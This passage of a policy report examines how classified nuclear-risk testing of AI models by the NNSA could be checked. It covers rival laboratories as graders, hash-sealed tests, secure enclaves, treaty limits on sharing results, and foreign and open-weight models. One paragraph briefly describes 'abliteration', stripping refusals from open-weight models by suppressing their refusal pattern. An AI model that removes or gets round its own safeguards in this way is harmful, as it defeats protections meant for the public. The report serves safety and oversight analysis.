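The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are organizations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, that do long-term research for the government without being part of it. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and money but thinks both would be manageable.

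Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are the outsiders best qualified to check the NNSA's grading when it tests AI models for nuclear risk. But they are federally funded research and development centers that the NNSA sponsors, so they depend on its money. A center that works mainly for the Defense Department would be more independent but would probably know less about weapon design.

Los Alamos could write a test and Livermore could mark it without being told which company made the model. The two laboratories have been rivals since the 1950s and have experience reviewing each other's weapons work. They could also both mark the same answers. If they agreed on 46 of 50, the NNSA could publish an agreement rate of 92 percent without revealing anything about a weapon. That rate would be decent evidence that the marks didn't depend on one physicist's opinion, although if each laboratory marked 80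 percent of the answers as wrong, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

DOE's inspector general investigates the department from inside. Auditors with clearances could establish whether a test took place, whether the NNSA had the right version of the model, and whether the report to the White House matched the test scores. They would be less able to judge whether the physics was right, though they could hire an expert to do so. The president can remove an inspector general, so the office is only moderately independent.

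Congress has more power than an auditor but less time. Its committees can question NNSA officials behind closed doors and cut the agency's budget if the answers are poor, but they first need to know what to ask about. Hickok notes that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs on Congress's behalf. The ATOMIC Act's yearly reports would help committees know what to ask about tests of AI models for nuclear risk.

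CAISI's silence suggests how oversight works without such reports. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials in June to ask that CAISI keep publishing where possible. The letter relied on the Wall Street Journal for the news that CAISI had been told to stop. Reporters can find out about a dispute over published evaluations, but they would have a much harder time noticing that a classified nuclear test was no longer being done carefully.

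### Publishing a summary

The NNSA could tell the public a lot about its testing without describing any test questions. To use invented numbers, it might report each year that it had tested nine models from four developers, six of them before release, that the median test took 24 days, and that two tests led to new safeguards. Real figures would show whether a testing program exists and whether it keeps up with the industry. The NNSA could probably also publish much of DOE's statement on the adequacy of its methods, including, for instance, any finding that it had no good way to test models with web access.

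Results are harder to publish. If the NNSA announced that a particular model gave serious help with weapons development, it would tell anyone seeking such help which model to use. Withholding the name works only if the finding could apply to enough different models. Anthropic is the only developer publicly known to have had its models tested by the NNSA, so readers might soon work out which model an anonymous finding described.

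Detailed scores would also reveal what American scientists consider important. If the NNSA published results for 30 narrow topics each year, a foreign weapons program would learn this from the choice of topics. DOE tries to prevent the same sort of leak when it forbids selective collections of public articles. A single overall grade would reveal far less. It would also be less useful to a developer deciding what to fix, but the developer can get that guidance privately.

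The NNSA could partly solve this by waiting to publish a model's grade until the developer has fixed the problem or withdrawn the model. That wouldn't work for open-weight models, since copies of the original would remain available.

### Enclaves and sealed tests

Some checks rely on computers instead of trusted people. A secure computing enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it. When the enclave starts, the chip produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. In principle, a developer could load its model, the NNSA could load its questions, and neither could read what the other supplied. The signed record would show which version of the model ran and with what settings.

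An enclave would mostly help with the developer's side of the problem. The isolated government networks that hosted Claude already keep the questions from the company, but an enclave would also protect the company's weights from the government and make it harder to substitute a weaker copy. Someone with a clearance would still have to read and grade any answer longer than a multiple-choice letter, and DOE would still have to approve the computer for Restricted Data. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have broken several generations of enclaves.

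A sealed test addresses the separate worry that testers might change the questions after seeing how a model did. It uses a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or make a second file with the same one. SHA-256, a widely used hash, has about 10^77 possible fingerprints, each 64 characters long.

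Say the NNSA writes 40 secret questions and answers in January, adds a long random number to the file, and publishes the file's fingerprint. In March it tests a model, which gets 12 right, or 30 percent. In September the model's successor gets 26 right, or 65 percent. A cleared auditor then recalculates the fingerprint from the secret file and finds that it matches the one from January, so the NNSA has not altered the questions or the answer key. If the test logs show that both models were given those questions, the agency can't have produced the increase by swapping in easier ones.

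The random number stops people from guessing the answer key. A key to ten questions with four options each has only 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible versions. If the NNSA published a fingerprint of the key alone, anyone with a laptop could calculate the fingerprint of every version within seconds and see which one matched. Adding a long random number makes this impractical, although classification officials might still be nervous about publishing anything derived from Restricted Data.

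The fingerprint proves only that nobody changed the questions. It would match just as well if all 40 questions came from a high school textbook, or if the physicist who wrote the key had got a third of the answers wrong. The NNSA could also seal ten tests and later open only the one with a convenient result, so it would have to announce the number of tests in advance and account for all of them.

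Developers could use the same method for their models. If a company published a fingerprint of the weights and settings it sent to the NNSA, an inspector inside the company could check whether the public version matched. Legitimate mismatches would be common because companies often adjust or compress a model before serving it to the public, but the company would at least have to explain them.

### Proving a nuclear fact without revealing it

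Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the object going into the dismantling plant is a real warhead, but the country won't let them learn how it is built. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which is a way to convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

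Their method compares the suspect object with a reference warhead that the inspectors have reason to believe is real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The country sends a beam of neutrons through each object and counts how many reach each point on a detector. An ordinary neutron image would reveal the design, so the country secretly preloads the detector with the negative of the expected image.

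At one point, for example, a real warhead might let 600 neutrons through, and the country would preload 400 counts there. At another it might let 250 through, and the country would preload 750. With a real warhead, the total is 1,000 at every point, apart from random noise, so the inspectors see a blank image and learn nothing about the design. If a dummy lets 900 neutrons through at the first point, the total there is 1,300, and the inspectors know that something is wrong.

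A dishonest country could preload a detector to suit a dummy warhead. To prevent this, inspectors have the country prepare two detectors, then choose at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the suspect object. If the country has tailored one to the dummy, that detector ends up on the reference warhead half the time, and the image does not come out blank. Over ten such rounds, the country would get away with cheating about once in 1,024 attempts. Researchers later demonstrated the basic comparison with metal cubes in place of warheads.

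The warhead method would not work for AI testing, although the government also wants to prove a nuclear fact there without revealing it. This is mainly because the method proves that two objects are the same. There is no reference model that everybody agrees is dangerous, and a new model could be dangerous in a way that no earlier one was. Deciding whether an answer would help a weapons program also takes a great deal of judgment, which counting neutrons does not.

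For software, a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof can do part of this checking. The NNSA could in principle use one to show that a particular sealed model scored 65 percent on a particular sealed test, without revealing the weights, the questions or the answers. Producing the proof for a large model would take far more computing than running the model. The method would also work best for multiple-choice questions, because an exact rule can mark them. The proof would show that the NNSA had added up the marks honestly, but it would not detect wrong answers in the key, which would make the score meaningless.

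## Developers and governments outside the American arrangement

A second government with its own weapons scientists could check the NNSA's assessments or test models that the NNSA never sees. Few governments could do this, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them, so it presumably has some retired designers. Any other government, much like an AI company, would lack the expertise to judge whether a model's weapons advice is correct.

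### What governments may tell each other

A country without weapons scientists could ask an ally that has them for help, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits what the ally can tell it. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I bars them from giving nuclear weapons to anyone and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make or acquire them.

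The ban on help would stop American scientists from discussing a weapon design with Germans or Australians, but not with British scientists. It probably allows the NNSA to warn Germany that a model is dangerous without saying why, because that wouldn't bring Germany any closer to a bomb. Telling German officials which of the model's answers were right would be much harder to defend.

A foreign government that sent a model's answers to the NNSA for marking would be asking for the kind of help that American officials once gave French nuclear weapons designers. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that the Americans had secretly provided "negative guidance" since the 1970s. The French described what they were doing, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. Such feedback can convey a lot of information, since the answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no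 questions can distinguish 2^20, or 1,048,576, possibilities.

American law is stricter than the treaty. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government may share Restricted Data on weapon design only under a formal agreement, and only with a country that has made "substantial progress" on its own atomic weapons. Congress wrote this exception in 1958 with Britain in mind, and the American and British governments signed their Mutual Defence Agreement within days. The agreement is still the main channel for sharing weapon designs. In 2024 the two governments dropped a clause that required them to renew part of it every ten years.

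### Britain

Britain has most of what a classified evaluation needs. AWE, a government-owned company, makes and maintains the country's warheads, and its *Annual Report and Accounts* describes work on both current weapons and new capabilities. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests frontier models.

There is no public sign that the UK AI Security Institute and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) have tested a model together. The institute had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its published testing areas include hacking, chemistry and biology, but not nuclear weapons. AWE doesn't appear to have announced any tests of AI models. Both may be keeping such work secret, as the NNSA and Anthropic did for about seven months after they began testing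 Claude.

The best hint of joint work is in the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which describes the Nuclear Threat Science program as the NNSA's lead for understanding how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The same program holds classified technical and policy exchanges with Britain and France under mutual defense agreements. The department doesn't list AI among the topics, but the American officials who work on AI threats already have a lawful way to discuss them with British weapons scientists, and it would be slightly surprising if AI had never come up.

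Britain's AWE could also be a good outside examiner for the NNSA's tests. It knows more about weapon design than the Defense Department's research centers do, and it doesn't depend on the NNSA for its budget. AWE could grade the same model answers that Livermore grades, as a second American laboratory might. Its grading would not be fully independent, because the two countries have shared design knowledge since 1958 and their scientists may share some mistakes.

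British testers also need access to the models, most of which are American. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, with the stated aim of securing American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

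Trump's executive order on hacking tests gives the American government up to 30 days with a model before other partners receive it. If American reviewers used all 30 days and the developer released the model the next day, British testers would have no time to test it before release. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" and get models early.

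The administration dropped the request less than three weeks after it became public, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Developers can apparently share unreleased models with the institute again. The arrangement still depends on the companies' consent, and the White House could presumably repeat its request.

If Britain did evaluate a model for nuclear risk, it could not share much of the result. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings. Australia is a non-nuclear-weapon state, so Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would bar Britain from sharing anything useful about weapon design under that agreement.

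### The European Union and France

The European Union has legal powers over developers that Britain lacks, but it has no weapons scientists. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and seek a fine if the developer refuses.

Most large developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that helps them show they comply with the AI Act. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk among four dangers that developers of the most capable models must assess. They have to assess the nuclear risk without full access to the relevant information, some of which is classified.

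The drafters evidently noticed the problem, because their examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials". A proxy is an unclassified task that should require much the same skill as a classified one. Testers might give a model a hard engineering problem from another industry and take success as a sign that it could handle the weapons problem too. The idea is sensible, but only someone who knows the classified task can tell whether the proxy resembles it, and that person's choice of proxy may reveal something about the task.

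The Code also calls for companies to hire independent evaluators. A company that finds nobody qualified after a reasonable search may go ahead without one, but it must allow for the added uncertainty. This exception could easily become the norm in testing for nuclear risk, because people with the relevant classified knowledge need a government's permission to use it.

In July 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety for its AI Office. One of the six lots covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A contractor could write threat scenarios and a better version of OpenAI's old nuclear questions, but it would need a government's permission to supply classified answers.

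France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and the military division of its atomic energy commission, the CEA, designs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member countries, so the EU's AI Office can't order the CEA to help test models. If the CEA volunteered, Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would restrict what it could tell an office that also serves 26 countries without nuclear weapons.

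A purely French test would avoid that difficulty. Mistral, the country's leading developer, is based in Paris, and the government set up a national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, in early 2025. INESIA's founding members include the French cybersecurity agency and a national computer science institute, but not the CEA. Neither INESIA nor the CEA appears to have announced a test of an AI model for nuclear risk.

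### China

China has weapons scientists, advanced AI developers and a government that can compel companies to cooperate. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, in Sichuan province, designs the country's nuclear warheads. It doesn't seem to have disclosed any testing of AI models, but it discloses very little about its work, so this is only weak evidence that no testing has taken place.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework is guidance and doesn't assign nuclear testing to anyone. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published one of the most thorough sets of Chinese risk tests. It covered hacking, biology, chemistry and several ways people might lose control of a model, but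 not nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Amazon have published tests with much the same gap, probably for a similar reason.

Some Chinese developers publish very little about safety. Z.ai, a Beijing company, reported no results on hacking ability or safeguards for its GLM-5.2 model, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Chinese companies submit safety assessments to regulators before offering a chatbot to the public, which outsiders generally can't read.

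### Open-weight models

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so any government can test the model without the company's consent. CAISI downloaded it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own servers. It checked the installation by reproducing the scores Z.ai had reported on two public tests of science and mathematics. A weapons laboratory could do the same on a classified network.

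The model is capable enough to be worth testing. It scored 91 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 74.5 percent on science olympiad problems, compared with 79 to 83 percent for three leading American models. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

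CAISI's assessment covers general ability, hacking and safeguards, but includes no nuclear results. Its biology test measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. A nuclear version would therefore need no secret answer key. It would show how readily the model discusses weapons, but the model's answers could still be wrong.

CAISI also left the model's built-in refusals in place, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. In one method, called abliteration, a programmer finds the pattern inside the model associated with refusing and suppresses it. The user can also run the model without a filter like Anthropic's.

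Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In 2025 researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts related to biological threats from a model's training data, and the model resisted a good deal of later training on the subject. Doing the same for nuclear risks would require a list of what to remove, and the NNSA's risk indicators would be a natural starting point. But users could still paste a document containing the removed information into the conversation, and a model that is good at physics could work out some of it.

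#### Whether the US government tests them for nuclear risk

The Department of Energy's budget request is the best public evidence that the United States at least intends to test open-weight models for nuclear risk. In it, the department promises to inform officials about the possible nuclear effects of both "open source and proprietary" AI, and asks for money to develop and keep experts who can evaluate frontier models promptly at the right classification level. The department wants another $152 million for the larger counterterrorism and counterproliferation program but doesn't say how much of that is for AI, and much of the increase would go to emergency equipment, training and forensics.

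The budget request describes plans and reports no completed test of any model. The department probably wrote it before Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June.

CAISI's published work doesn't fill the gap. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, and they found security weaknesses and political bias. CAISI and the British institute also jointly evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the hacking results. There may be other assessments that nobody outside the government has seen. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department in August 2026 why CAISI had been unable to publish its model assessments.

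#### What a government could do with a bad result

If a classified test shows that a closed model gives dangerous help, the developer can add safeguards or delay the release. Developers lose that control once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government could still warn nuclear sites and watch more closely for people seeking nuclear material.

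The White House excluded open models from its voluntary framework, although officials told companies in August that they were considering adding them, according to the Daily Signal (2026). Adding them might help with American models, whose developers could submit them before publication, but it would do little about Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other tools that officials have considered, such as making American companies that host Chinese models accept liability for security breaches. That could protect the companies' customers from hackers, but a weapons program abroad could still use its own copy of a Chinese model.

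The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't offer an easy remedy either. It binds governments, so a company that publishes model weights doesn't break it. A nuclear-weapon state might struggle to argue that it had not assisted anyone if it let a company publish a model that it knew could help another country build a bomb. No government appears to have faced that accusation.

Classified tests of closed models can still give useful warning about open ones. Suppose the NNSA found in January that a closed American model could help with a difficult step in weapons development. If open models remained six months behind, as GLM-5.2 was overall, the agency could expect a downloadable model with the same ability around July, and governments would have until then to tighten the security of nuclear material. But the lag varies by subject. In hacking, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months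 older, and nobody has published a comparable figure for nuclear weapons.

### Work that needs no secrets

Guards and locks can stop a thief no matter which AI model helped plan the theft, so the proposals from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation become more attractive as open-weight models improve. Lackner and Kara, who wrote the center's report, argue that most of the responsibility will fall on nuclear regulators and operators, because a malicious person can easily disable an open model's safeguards and some developers may never add any.

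Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and execution. The specialists they consulted expected AI to help most with the first two, by combining public records and perhaps guessing what officials had blacked out. Some doubted that this was new, since older software could already sift large amounts of data. Lackner and Kara want operators to reconsider what they publish, check suppliers more carefully, prepare staff for convincing AI-written messages, and look for single failures that could disable several safety or security systems at once.

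Another proposal is for regular, informal meetings between AI developers and nuclear security specialists, which civil society groups could host. The rules would bar anyone from attributing a remark to the person who made it. A developer from Paris or Beijing could attend without an American clearance, but would not have to attend or change its model afterward.

The proposals leave two large gaps. To keep their project manageable, Lackner and Kara excluded sites that hold strong radioactive sources but no nuclear material, such as many hospitals. Someone seeking the ingredients of a radiological weapon might look there. Better site security also does little to stop a government that makes its own plutonium and wants help designing a weapon.

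The United States could share testing methods with other countries without sharing weapons secrets. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, collected advice from 15 national laboratory experts for the NNSA's international security office. Nearly all of those who replied wanted the office to bring AI developers, nuclear security staff and regulators together. Several also suggested that it develop evaluation methods and realistic test scenarios for partner countries, and the group generally agreed that it should not certify products. Their advice concerned AI that guards nuclear sites, such as software that monitors security cameras. The same approach could work for chatbots, with a foreign regulator testing them against its own sites and keeping the results private.

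The Vienna Center's recommendations give no role to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it inspects civilian nuclear material and publishes security guidance. The agency could reasonably add AI to that guidance or run exercises based on a fictional facility.

The IAEA would be a poor place to test a model's knowledge of weapon design, because its staff come from all over the world and most of its member states have no nuclear weapons. When Libya gave up its weapons program and surrendered bomb designs in early 2004, the agency put the documents under seal, and they went to the United States for safekeeping. The answer key for a classified evaluation would need similar protection.
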